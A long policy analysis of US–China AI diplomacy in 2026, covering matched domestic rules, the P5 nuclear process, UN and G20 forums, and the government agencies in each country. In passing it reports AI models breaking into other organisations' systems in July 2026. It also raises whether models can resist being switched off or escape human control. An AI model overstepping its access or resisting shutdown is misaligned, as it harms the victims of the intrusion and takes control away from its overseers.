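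The White House says both leaders accepted the term "super intelligence". When reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it, a spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The reply avoids contradicting Trump but does not say that China agreed to anything. Trump can therefore tell Americans that Xi accepted his term without Xi having to use it.

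Both leaders needed that flexibility at home. Earlier in September, Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media had called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive "fearmongering" to help America, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Neither government could then easily sign a text that repeated the warnings, but both could promise to discuss "risks and benefits" without repeating them.

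The wording also let Washington present the deal as no threat to American companies. Kratsios could announce that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports, without contradicting the fact sheet. Beijing could present itself as Washington's equal in deciding how the world handles AI. In Hass and Chan's interview, published before the May summit, Chan expected Xi to use such talks to show the world that the two countries were working together. Both September texts describe a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which suits that purpose.

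Parallel wording worked here because the two governments promised only to talk and to set up a line of communication, and neither had to change its domestic rules. Matching domestic rules is harder because the two countries start with very different ones.

### Rules that one side could adopt first

Bessent said in November that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had already indicated what it might want from the United States. In a post shortly before the September talks, quoted by the Center for American Progress, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies. CCTV asked Washington to publish how it identifies dangerous models and to submit American developers to outside audits.

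The think tank is too generous when it argues that the United States has mostly met this demand already. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the federal testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 is still secret, so China cannot match it. Washington has also used export controls to hold back American models, which officials in Beijing could easily mistake for another attempt to keep technology from China. Osgood insisted on announcing each step for this reason.

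The table sets out the main candidates for matching and what is publicly known about them in 2026.

| Measure | United States | China | Does it help if the other side does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | California requires large developers to publish one; the federal framework is secret | A national framework without binding force; mandatory registration and testing of many models | Yes |
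| Release rules for open-weight models | The federal framework exempts Chinese open-weight models | No publicly known danger threshold for publishing weights | Only partly |
| Incident reporting laws | California gives large developers 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Network operators must report significant cyber incidents within hours; no general AI equivalent is publicly known | Yes |
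| Open publication of research on controlling AI | Left largely to companies and universities | Left largely to companies and universities | Yes |
| Stated military limits | Pentagon rules on human judgment, and the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen | General statements that AI must stay under human control | Very little |

China has more national AI rules than the United States, though it wrote many of them to control information. Sheehan describes a system of registration, tests and technical standards that regulators have extended to the labeling of AI-generated content, to companion chatbots and, more recently, to agents. He thinks Americans could learn from how the system works without copying its censorship. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the research group Concordia AI finds that Chinese concern has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can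 do. This is closer to what American testers worry about.

Research on controlling AI is the easiest measure for one country to start alone. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest findings, but argues that the United States could gain even if only Americans did so. Chinese developers might build the methods into their open-weight models, which people download worldwide, making accidents with those models less likely. Such work has an audience in China. Concordia AI counted about 60% more Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. The argument holds only for methods that mainly improve safety, because a paper on how to get around a model's safeguards could help attackers as much as defenders.

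How well rules against misuse work depends on the country with the weakest rules. Chan wants the two governments to adopt common, non-binding guidelines on what frontier models should refuse to help with, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Otherwise criminals can choose whichever country's model is less restricted, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". An American rule that applied only to American models might make those models safer but send the most dangerous users to models from other countries.

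Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* suggests how a rule in one country could influence companies in the other. The United States would require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open-weight model had passed American safety tests before hosting it. This would give Chinese developers who want foreign users a commercial reason to pass. China might create a similar system or rely on the American one. But a model could still spread through other sites, and Beijing would suspect protectionism unless American open-weight models had to pass the same tests.

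Two further ideas would require no new law. The Center for American Progress cites a Reuters report that Washington had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center considers self-policing inadequate after the July break-ins. An American company might also hesitate to send a Chinese rival details of an attack. Xiao Qian suggests joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. In a parallel exercise, the two governments could separately work through the same imaginary accident and later compare what went wrong, without revealing their crisis plans to each other.

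Military limits are the poorest candidates for matching steps. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States has not matched the promise. Many American officials doubt that China would keep it in a war, and some US allies rely on the American threat of first use. A promise about software in weapons would be at least as hard to check. The understanding that Reuters reported after Shenzhen would be a stronger starting point if either military published a rule to carry it out.

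All of this could turn into bargaining. Sheehan warns against letting China offer more safety in return for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will pursue it half-heartedly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls, access to American models and policy on open models out of the talks. Unilateral steps have the advantage that the two delegations don't have to negotiate them. Beijing could, for example, set its own release rule for open-weight models.

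Washington could sensibly start by publishing the June framework without the details that would help an attacker. It could also say that it will keep the framework for at least a year and hopes China will set a danger threshold for open-weight releases in that time. Publication would have few drawbacks, since American companies already have to know what the government expects of them. China could begin by requiring all developers of models comparable to GLM-5.3 to delay publishing the weights by two weeks, as Z.ai did. Anyone could check the delay by comparing two dates, but the dates would not show how thorough the tests were.

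### What neither side can see

Sceptics object that these are the parts of AI development that matter least. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026 were internal, so a rule about releases would not have covered them. A company could also publish an excellent safety framework and ignore it when a competitor got ahead, and the other government would not see that it had done so.

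The repeated game shows how serious this is. Suppose that the other side has only some chance, *p*, of noticing when a country cheats in a given round. Cheating for one round still gains 2 points at once. If it comes to light, it costs 2 points in every later round, which is worth 2d / (1 − d) today. Restraint holds if

2 ≤ p × 2d / (1 − d), which gives d ≥ 1 / (1 + p).

| Chance of noticing in each round | Lowest value of *d* at which restraint holds |
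|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.99 |

If a breach had a 1% chance of being detected, almost no real government would be patient enough to keep complying. The objection about detection therefore rules out matching limits on secret training runs with today's methods, and Bessent's remark about a pause is hard to fault on this point. The objection has little force against a rule on when companies may publish weights, because a breach is almost certain to be noticed. It also doesn't apply to measures that a country would want anyway, since those don't depend on catching anyone.

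Each side can also see different things about the other. American testers have better access to Chinese models than Chinese testers have to American ones. But American companies face scrutiny from reporters, courts and state regulators, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins themselves. Washington would have less reason to expect such disclosure from a Chinese laboratory. Because each country would find different measures easier to check, copying the other side's rule exactly may not be the most useful response.

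Sheehan has a partial answer for what stays hidden. American officials cannot take a Chinese counterpart's word that China takes a risk seriously, but over several meetings they can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about the problem and worked on safeguards. Without that information, each government will assume the worst. This approach is reasonable but limited, and Sheehan does not call it a guarantee. People can understand a danger well and still not act to reduce it, as Soviet scientists did when they built germ weapons.

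Without inspections, a signed agreement would give neither country more access to the other's laboratories than matching unsigned steps would, but it would make backing out politically harder. A later president could drop an American measure taken without an agreement as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rules for AI companies. Being easy to reverse makes a first step less risky for Washington but gives Beijing less reason to rely on it.

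## Taking the measures to the five nuclear powers and wider forums

Making a promise in front of more governments can make it harder to reverse. Sun suggests that Washington and Beijing do this with the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, first encouraging Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, then taking it to the United Nations. These five countries are the P5, the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. Four of them have already made some version of the promise, so extending it to all five mostly means persuading Russia.

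### Starting with two, or starting with many

A US–China promise leaves out Russia, the country with the most warheads. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 involved American and Soviet missiles. A Russian warning system that relied too heavily on AI would endanger Americans regardless of what Xi had promised.

Other governments also dislike deals that two great powers make without them. After the May summit, Liu wrote that American allies might hear about such deals only afterwards and worry that the United States and China were settling technology controls and regional security without consulting them. Sun says that cooperation on AI is not meant to create a "G2". Japan or Britain is more likely to defend a rule that it helped to write.

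The reverse route starts in a larger forum, where the United States and China both join a text that somebody else has drafted, so neither has to be seen conceding anything to the other. They did this with the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to begin official talks on AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Each government co-sponsored the other's text, and both passed without a vote. Even in June 2019, during a tariff war, Trump and Xi accepted the same AI principles at a G20 summit. All these texts were vague, as they usually have to be to win such broad support.

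This kind of political cover suits Beijing better than Washington. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025), who work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, name the UN's role as one of the main disagreements between the two countries. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, while Trump's officials see large forums as the first step towards global control. A senator might attack Trump less fiercely for signing a text that India, Japan and Britain had also signed, but White House advisers would be suspicious of the text for the same reason.

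Cold War diplomats combined the two routes. In August 1967, after long private talks, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the NPT to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries then won changes, which gave them some reason to regard the treaty as theirs. The two superpowers did the same with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1971. For AI, the United States and China would agree on the wording before showing it to any other country. This would take longer than a summit announcement but give third countries less chance to derail the agreement.

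### How the P5 process works

Britain started the P5 process with a conference in London in 2009, partly to show the other members of the NPT that the nuclear powers took their disarmament duties seriously. The process has no headquarters or staff of its own, and the five countries take turns chairing it for roughly a year each. Britain took over from China in 2025, and France is next. Officials and experts do most of the work, some of it in working groups on a single subject, such as the China-led group that produced a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. The five decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

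The five nuclear powers' most prominent joint text is their January 2022 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022), the version that the Chinese Foreign Ministry released through China Daily, also describes avoiding war among the five and reducing strategic risks as "our foremost responsibilities". Each country said it intended to strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A sentence on AI would fit naturally there, because a launch that follows a machine error is one kind of unintended use.

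Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. The five have continued to meet, mainly through officials and experts, but have produced nothing of similar weight. They had apparently made little progress on AI by the end of 2025. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Russia was still arguing then that the nuclear powers should discuss AI in nuclear command among themselves before the UN took it up.

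The glossary may be the easiest place to begin, because the five powers could add "human control" and a few related terms without committing to anything, and China has already worked on it. A political statement would be harder, partly because each member has its own aims. In 2024 China proposed a treaty in which the five would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Beijing could ask for progress on that treaty in return for a statement on AI, and the United States, Britain and France would almost certainly refuse.

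### Four promises and one gap

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper for the NPT's review conference to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. That wording also covers early warning, advice and the transmission of orders, which the 2024 US–China statement leaves out.

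In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement and said that one from the P5 would be very welcome. China agreed to the shorter, one-sentence statement with Biden six months later, but Russia has joined neither text.

Russia could probably sign the narrow version without changing anything, because its published nuclear doctrine already reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Its reluctance probably has more to do with who is sponsoring the idea, or with a wish for concessions in return, than with any plan to let a computer decide, though this is only an inference. The Soviet Perimeter system still gives other countries a reason to want Moscow's promise in writing.

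A five-power text might have to use the narrower wording, since China and Russia would both have to accept it. Britain and France would then be signing something weaker than their 2022 promise. They could avoid undermining that promise by stating that it still stands.

The NPT's review conferences, held about every five years, also depend on consensus, so although they seem a natural venue for such a text, one country could block it over a dispute unrelated to AI. In August 2022, Russia blocked the entire final document because of its wording on the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

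The P5 members met again in New York in April and May 2026, but later events suggest the gap remained. The Shenzhen declaration in November did not mention AI. In early December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). They would have had less reason to ask if the P5 had already jointly promised to do so.

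### How the nuclear powers voted at the UN

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted for the first time on AI in nuclear command. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish national policies affirming this. The Assembly voted on two related texts the same day, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the results.

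| Resolution | Yes | No | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | No | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | No | Not among those opposed or abstaining |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | No | Abstained |

No nuclear-armed state voted for the first resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea opposed it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

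The nuclear powers' explanations suggest that they objected to the resolution for reasons other than opposition to human control. According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia objected to the forum. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored differences in how nuclear states manage their forces and what they disclose about them.

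A P5 statement could meet most of these objections. The nuclear powers would write it themselves, which would satisfy Russia's stated demand that they talk first. They could also say that AI may help a leader as well as mislead one. But Russia voted against all three resolutions, so it may object to more than the choice of forum.

Washington's position has moved further than Beijing's. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) reports that the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024. When a similar one came up a year later, the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The 2025 resolution set up only three days of informal talks in Geneva and a summary of them.

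The vote on nuclear command put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session and gave diplomats an agreed phrase to cite. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the vote as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The second limit is more serious, because the 118 governments that voted in favour can establish what most of the world expects but have no nuclear command systems to change.

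### Three of the five in Shenzhen

Britain and France promised in 2022 to maintain human control, so if Putin joined Trump and Xi in a statement on it, all five nuclear powers would have made that commitment. The United States, China and Russia, which met in Shenzhen on 19 November, could agree on the statement without Britain and France. The nuclear-risk dialogue that the three announced would be the natural place to draft it.

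Trump likes this kind of statement. Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026) reports that at the White House a day later, he presented the declaration as a formal agreement that nuclear conflict must never be allowed to happen. The P5 had made nearly the same statement almost five years earlier.

But Russia may attach conditions to its signature. The third of the declaration's four points, in the text published by Xinhua, warns the International Criminal Court, which issued an arrest warrant for Putin in 2023, not to abuse its jurisdiction. Britain and France are members of the court and could hardly have signed that paragraph. Terms added to secure Russia's signature can therefore keep other countries from signing, unless the drafters limit the text to one subject.

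There is also little evidence yet that the three-power format will last. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) found no immediate concrete breakthroughs. Michael Froman writes in Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin’s First Trilateral* (2026) that "optics took precedence over substance" and asks whether the triumvirate "has legs". The P5 process is slower, but it has a chair and a routine to fall back on if the dialogue on nuclear risks never takes place.

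### What the other forums could carry

None of the wider forums suits every measure, and the two governments do not want the same ones.

| Forum | Who takes part | Recent step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 | Voted against the panel | Favours a central role for the UN |
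| REAIM, the summits on responsible military AI | Any government the host invites; 85 attended in 2026 | 35 countries signed a declaration in Spain in February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| International AI summits | Governments, companies and researchers | More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026 | Host | Xi plans to attend |
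| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to governments, with an emphasis on developing countries | China proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai | Wants to counter Chinese influence in such bodies | Sponsor |

**The UN panel** could help address the lack of agreed units for measuring AI risks. Its members, who include Americans and Chinese, serve as individuals and summarise evidence rather than negotiate. If they reached a joint finding on whether current models can resist being switched off, both governments could cite it in a statement acknowledging the risk of losing control of AI. Because the US opposes the panel, the finding would carry less weight in Washington than in Beijing, even if American scientists had helped to write it. The panel and the UN dialogue on AI governance cover only civilian AI, so neither could address nuclear command. The UN scheduled the dialogue's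 first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

The **REAIM** summits cover the right subject, military AI, but the two countries that matter most have stopped endorsing their results. The United States and China both endorsed the first call to action, in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the result of the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the result in Spain in 2026. The United States also had its own declaration on military AI, which Camp and Bachman say 55 countries had endorsed by early 2025, but China was not among them. The REAIM summits remain useful for comparing definitions of human control, but they are a poor place to announce a US–China commitment because their declarations now come mainly from other countries.

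After the United States refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, India hosted the next summit and moved the emphasis further from safety towards economic benefits and access. Both the United States and China endorsed the outcome. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. Both countries might accept a short sentence on loss of control there, repeating what they accepted at Bletchley, if the rest of the text said enough about economic growth.

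**The G20** is the best of the wider forums in the near term. Trump is hosting and has a say in the whole agenda, so the White House cannot easily describe the result as a UN scheme to control AI. The G20's members include all five recognised nuclear powers and India. In Bali in November 2022, nine months into the war in Ukraine, its leaders declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Bessent would be a natural sponsor, because finance ministers do much of the group's work. But the group mostly deals with economics, and officials would need to have wording ready within days of Shenzhen. Trump has also excluded South Africa, a full member, from this year's meetings, which might make it harder to claim that the whole group had agreed.

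**The Chinese organisation** could offer training, shared tools and perhaps basic safety standards to countries that build few models of their own. Sun suggests joint US–China pilot projects under existing UN frameworks, on subjects such as disaster management and the early detection of epidemics. Similar projects might suit this organisation, but they would do little about frontier models. The United States is unlikely to join, because its AI Action Plan aims to resist Chinese influence in international bodies and this one has its headquarters in Shanghai.

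### More signatures and more vetoes

The more governments that must agree to a text, the more likely it is that one will refuse. Suppose that each government would accept a particular sentence with a probability of 95%, whatever the others did. Under a consensus rule, the chance that *n* governments all agree is 0.95ⁿ:

- two governments: about 90%
- five governments: about 77%
- twenty governments: about 36%

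Governments do not decide independently. Allies tend to move together, which raises the chance of agreement above these figures. A determined opponent lowers it. If Russia has a 20% chance of accepting a sentence, a P5 text containing that sentence has at most a 20% chance of being agreed, however keen the other four are.

Talks on autonomous weapons show that the obstacle in a wide forum can be the United States itself as well as a third country. Diplomats have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, in a forum that requires consensus. In November 2026 they committed to developing rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but Russian opposition weakened the outcome. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States among the big arms producers whose resistance weakened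 it. The text left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The talks ended at about the time Bessent was telling American television viewers that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

Voting removes the veto but creates other problems. In late November, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft on the civilian uses of AI, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected and that 47 countries abstained. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* puts abstentions at 42. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December. It includes a paragraph on respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, which Western governments would normally welcome, but the vote was also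 about who would lead the discussion.

Only two years earlier, the Assembly had passed the American and Chinese resolutions on AI without a vote. If a new text reached the floor without prior private agreement between the US and China, the vote could easily divide states into friends and rivals again. The 1967 method, in which the two powers first agree on identical wording, would protect against this better than seeking more co-sponsors.

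### What to widen and what to keep between two

Of the proposed measures, a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons would gain the most from including more countries. Every nuclear state that adopts the rule reduces a danger to the others, and a state reveals almost nothing by adopting it. The P5 leave out four nuclear-armed countries. Two of these, India and Pakistan, have less time than most to judge a warning, because their missiles could reach each other in minutes. It would make sense for the US and China to publish a shared sentence first, then ask Russia to join and leave the text open for any other country to adopt. They should not delay their own commitment until Russia agrees.

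An acknowledgment that AI could escape human control would also be more useful if more countries signed it, since an escaped model could spread through computers in countries that build no frontier models. So would rules on what models should refuse to help with, because criminals refused by US and Chinese models could turn to a French or Emirati one.

It is less clear whether a statement on AI and biological weapons should involve other countries from the start. A separate promise by two of the many parties to the Biological Weapons Convention looks odd unless others can join it. But negotiating with Russia could revive its accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and starting in the convention's working group could take years because the group needs consensus. The two governments could publish the statement first and send it to the group afterwards.

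How widely to extend cooperation on testing depends on what the testers share. The United States and China already sit on the international standards committee for AI, which could adopt common definitions and rules for reporting scores. Joint tests should involve few teams, because each extra team makes it more likely that a successful attack or a private set of tasks will leak.

The incident channel would work less well with more countries in it. A Chinese official who knows that an alert will also go to Moscow, Paris and London will put less in it and need more people's permission to send it. In the first hour of an incident, five duty desks might send five different versions of the facts. It would be better for the other countries to set up similar channels than to join this one, although linking every pair of the five powers would take ten separate lines.

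A wider forum can still help in a simpler way, by giving governments contacts in other countries. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials whom other governments can reach about cyber incidents, and more than 100 countries have named someone. If the server behind a blackout is in Brazil or Kenya, the duty officers in Washington and Beijing will need someone to call there more than they need another country to sign an agreement.

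## Which agencies would carry the measures out

Any measure beyond a statement by the two presidents needs an office in each government to run it, and the two governments are poorly matched. In both countries, the people who know how to test AI models have little power, and the powerful agencies lack that expertise. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Trade and finance officials, who have good access to Trump and Xi but don't specialize in AI, currently lead the talks.

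### A promise with nobody to call

The American and Chinese presidents could promise to exchange methods for testing AI models, and both governments could keep that promise without getting a known flaw corrected. Suppose an engineer at CAISI, the American testing body, finds a flaw in a test that Chinese developers also use. The obvious organisation to tell is CnAISDA, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that CnAISDA's listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua University. A professor there may understand the flaw but cannot make a company repeat the test. The Cyberspace Administration of China could, but it has little experience of discussing technical matters with foreign officials. The CAISI engineer cannot promise anything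 on behalf of American companies either.

Asia Society thinks the Geneva talks of 2024 ended because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, and no institution with technical knowledge and authority over models could continue the work when the American president changed. A simpler explanation is that the new administration didn't much want the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the administration as lukewarm about them and more interested in chips. Both explanations can be true, since a dialogue that depends on a few White House officials will end under a president who has other priorities.

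### Who can do what in Washington

Treasury leads the AI dialogue because it grew out of trade negotiations that Trump put Bessent in charge of. The department administers sanctions and screens investments for security risks, but it has no authority over how companies test or release models. Asia Society expects the small staff around Bessent to be stretched because so many other agencies want to be involved.

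Commerce has much stronger legal power over models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that no foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it concluded that it could not comply any other way, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The United States has no standard process for judging when a model is dangerous, according to the same article, so it falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure.

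CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but it can only make recommendations. Its political position is also weak. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, because of his earlier work at Anthropic. Commerce replaced him with Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Its reports on two Chinese models came out in July, so the pause was either short or did not cover Chinese models. Chinese officials considering working with CAISI could reasonably worry that its leadership would change again within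 a year.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs the security agencies and CAISI to develop a secret test of hacking ability that determines which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access to those models before release. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency, which both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, to insist on a major role. But Asia Society does not think an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of talks with China, so the officials who know the test's threshold are among the least likely to discuss it with their Chinese counterparts.

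The Energy Department might be easier to include. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting for dangerous nuclear and radiological knowledge. Asia Society suggests that nuclear, radiological and biological misuse of AI could be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread. American experts could not show Chinese visitors the tests, but they could describe how they organise them and work with a company.

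The State Department has the diplomats and runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Its arms control bureau deals with escalation and new technologies, and Elmgren and Koh expect the department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats to cover AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The department cannot test an AI model or restrict its release.

The Pentagon would have to put the Shenzhen understanding into practice. Since 1999, US law has barred it from exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by revealing information about certain subjects, including nuclear operations and surveillance. The law would probably allow a conversation about what "human control" means, but it might bar a detailed one about AI in missile warning.

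Only the White House can coordinate all these departments. The National Security Council helped lead the Geneva talks. The Office of Science and Technology Policy under Kratsios helped write the AI Action Plan, but Asia Society says he does not appear to have put much effort into the governance of frontier models. Congress's spending laws have also restricted that office's bilateral dealings with China since 2011, although Justice Department lawyers concluded that year that Congress could not stop it from conducting diplomacy. David Sacks, who had coordinated AI policy from the White House, left that post in March 2026.

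### Who can do what in Beijing

China has more binding AI rules than the United States and just as many agencies with a claim to authority over AI. The table draws mainly on Asia Society and on Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which warns that outsiders find the internal politics very hard to follow.

| Body | Powers over AI | Value as a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces most binding rules; makes developers register models and test them before launch | Best on testing, but used to domestic work and to policing content |
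| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and computing infrastructure; has coordinated AI policy among ministries since 2023, without any public announcement | Could lead a delegation; does little on model safety |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets industrial standards; its institutes test and certify products | Useful technical support |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and advises the leadership on long-term trends | Good for discussing where AI is heading; limited role in regulation |
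| Foreign Ministry | Represents China in international AI talks | Experienced, but cannot direct the other ministries |
| Commerce Ministry | Controls exports and responds to foreign sanctions | Already part of the trade talks; no known role in testing models |

Party rank matters as much as these formal powers. The Cyberspace Administration serves a Communist Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so a warning sent to it may reach Xi faster than one sent to the Foreign Ministry. Vice Premier He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, and used to run the planning commission, which a protégé now heads. This gives his trade team an informal route into AI policy that the Commerce Ministry lacks.

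CnAISDA took its form partly because China wanted to be invited to the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which the Biden administration was preparing in 2024. Sheehan writes that foreign contacts told Chinese experts that China would need its own institute to be considered. Parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control it, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations, which opened in February 2025. Singer and colleagues point out that this meant the government did not have to choose among the competitors.

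CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. Sheehan heard that it comes under the planning commission, but it is not formally part of the government. It does not regulate anyone or test models itself, though some of its members do test them, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, so American officials would find it awkward to work with.

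Although their legal status differs, neither CAISI nor CnAISDA can stop a company from releasing a model. CAISI's own staff run tests and can speak for a government department, whereas an agreement with CnAISDA would still need separate promises from the members that own the laboratories.

The Chinese military is separate from all of this and answers to the Central Military Commission. The Ministry of National Defense mostly handles foreign contacts and has no troops of its own. Since 2018 the military has also had groups that follow commercial technology and report through their own channels. In a crisis, Xi could receive one account of an AI incident from the Cyberspace Administration and another from the military.

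### The natural counterparts for each measure

| Measure | United States | China | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over military decisions | Pentagon, with the White House | Central Military Commission, through the Ministry of National Defense | A civilian finance official announced the understanding; the Chinese ministry that meets foreigners does not command the forces |
| Incident channel | State Department, with CAISI | Foreign Ministry, with the Cyberspace Administration | Civilian desks may have to explain a military accident |
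| Testing exchange | CAISI, with the Energy Department's laboratories | Testing members of CnAISDA, with the Cyberspace Administration | A government office faces an association without regulatory powers |
| Statement on loss of control | White House and State Department, advised by CAISI | Foreign Ministry, advised by the Cyberspace Administration | A technical office may end up negotiating with diplomats |
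| Statement on AI and biological weapons | State Department's arms control bureau | Foreign Ministry's arms control department | Diplomats match, but defence laboratories answer to others |

The two statements are the easiest measures to staff. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry also coordinates the ministry's work on AI, so one Chinese team could negotiate both. Diplomats don't need a laboratory to complete a statement, but other agencies would have to carry out anything it requires of developers or scientists, and those agencies may never have met their counterparts in the other country.

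For the incident channel, Elmgren and Koh also consider making the Cyberspace Administration the main Chinese host, because messages would then reach technical staff immediately. The agency has one name as a party body and another as a government office, and they recommend using the government name. The agency also oversees China's computer emergency team, which already deals with foreign teams about ordinary cyber incidents. Those contacts would help in an incident involving a criminal's AI agent but not one involving a military drone, because the emergency team has no authority over the military.

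The mismatch is most serious for the military measure, because neither Bessent nor He, who lead the talks, is in a military chain of command.

### What diplomats achieved in 2024

China put the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge at the Geneva talks. According to Tokenfeed's *Two superpowers agree to talk about the thing neither can control*, Rush Doshi, who led AI negotiations with China for Biden, thought sending the Foreign Ministry instead of a technical agency had limited the talks.

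That complaint seems only partly fair, given who attended. In Sheehan's account, the Chinese delegation also included the science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and a party commission on foreign affairs. The Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and, Sheehan believes, Commerce. China brought its AI regulator but had diplomats who manage relations with the United States lead the delegation. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, as it had with climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risks.

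The Geneva talks produced no joint project, but six months later Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. This is roughly what one would expect from diplomats, who are good at agreeing on statements. The talks did not test whether technical officials would have done better.

### What the trade channel gains and risks

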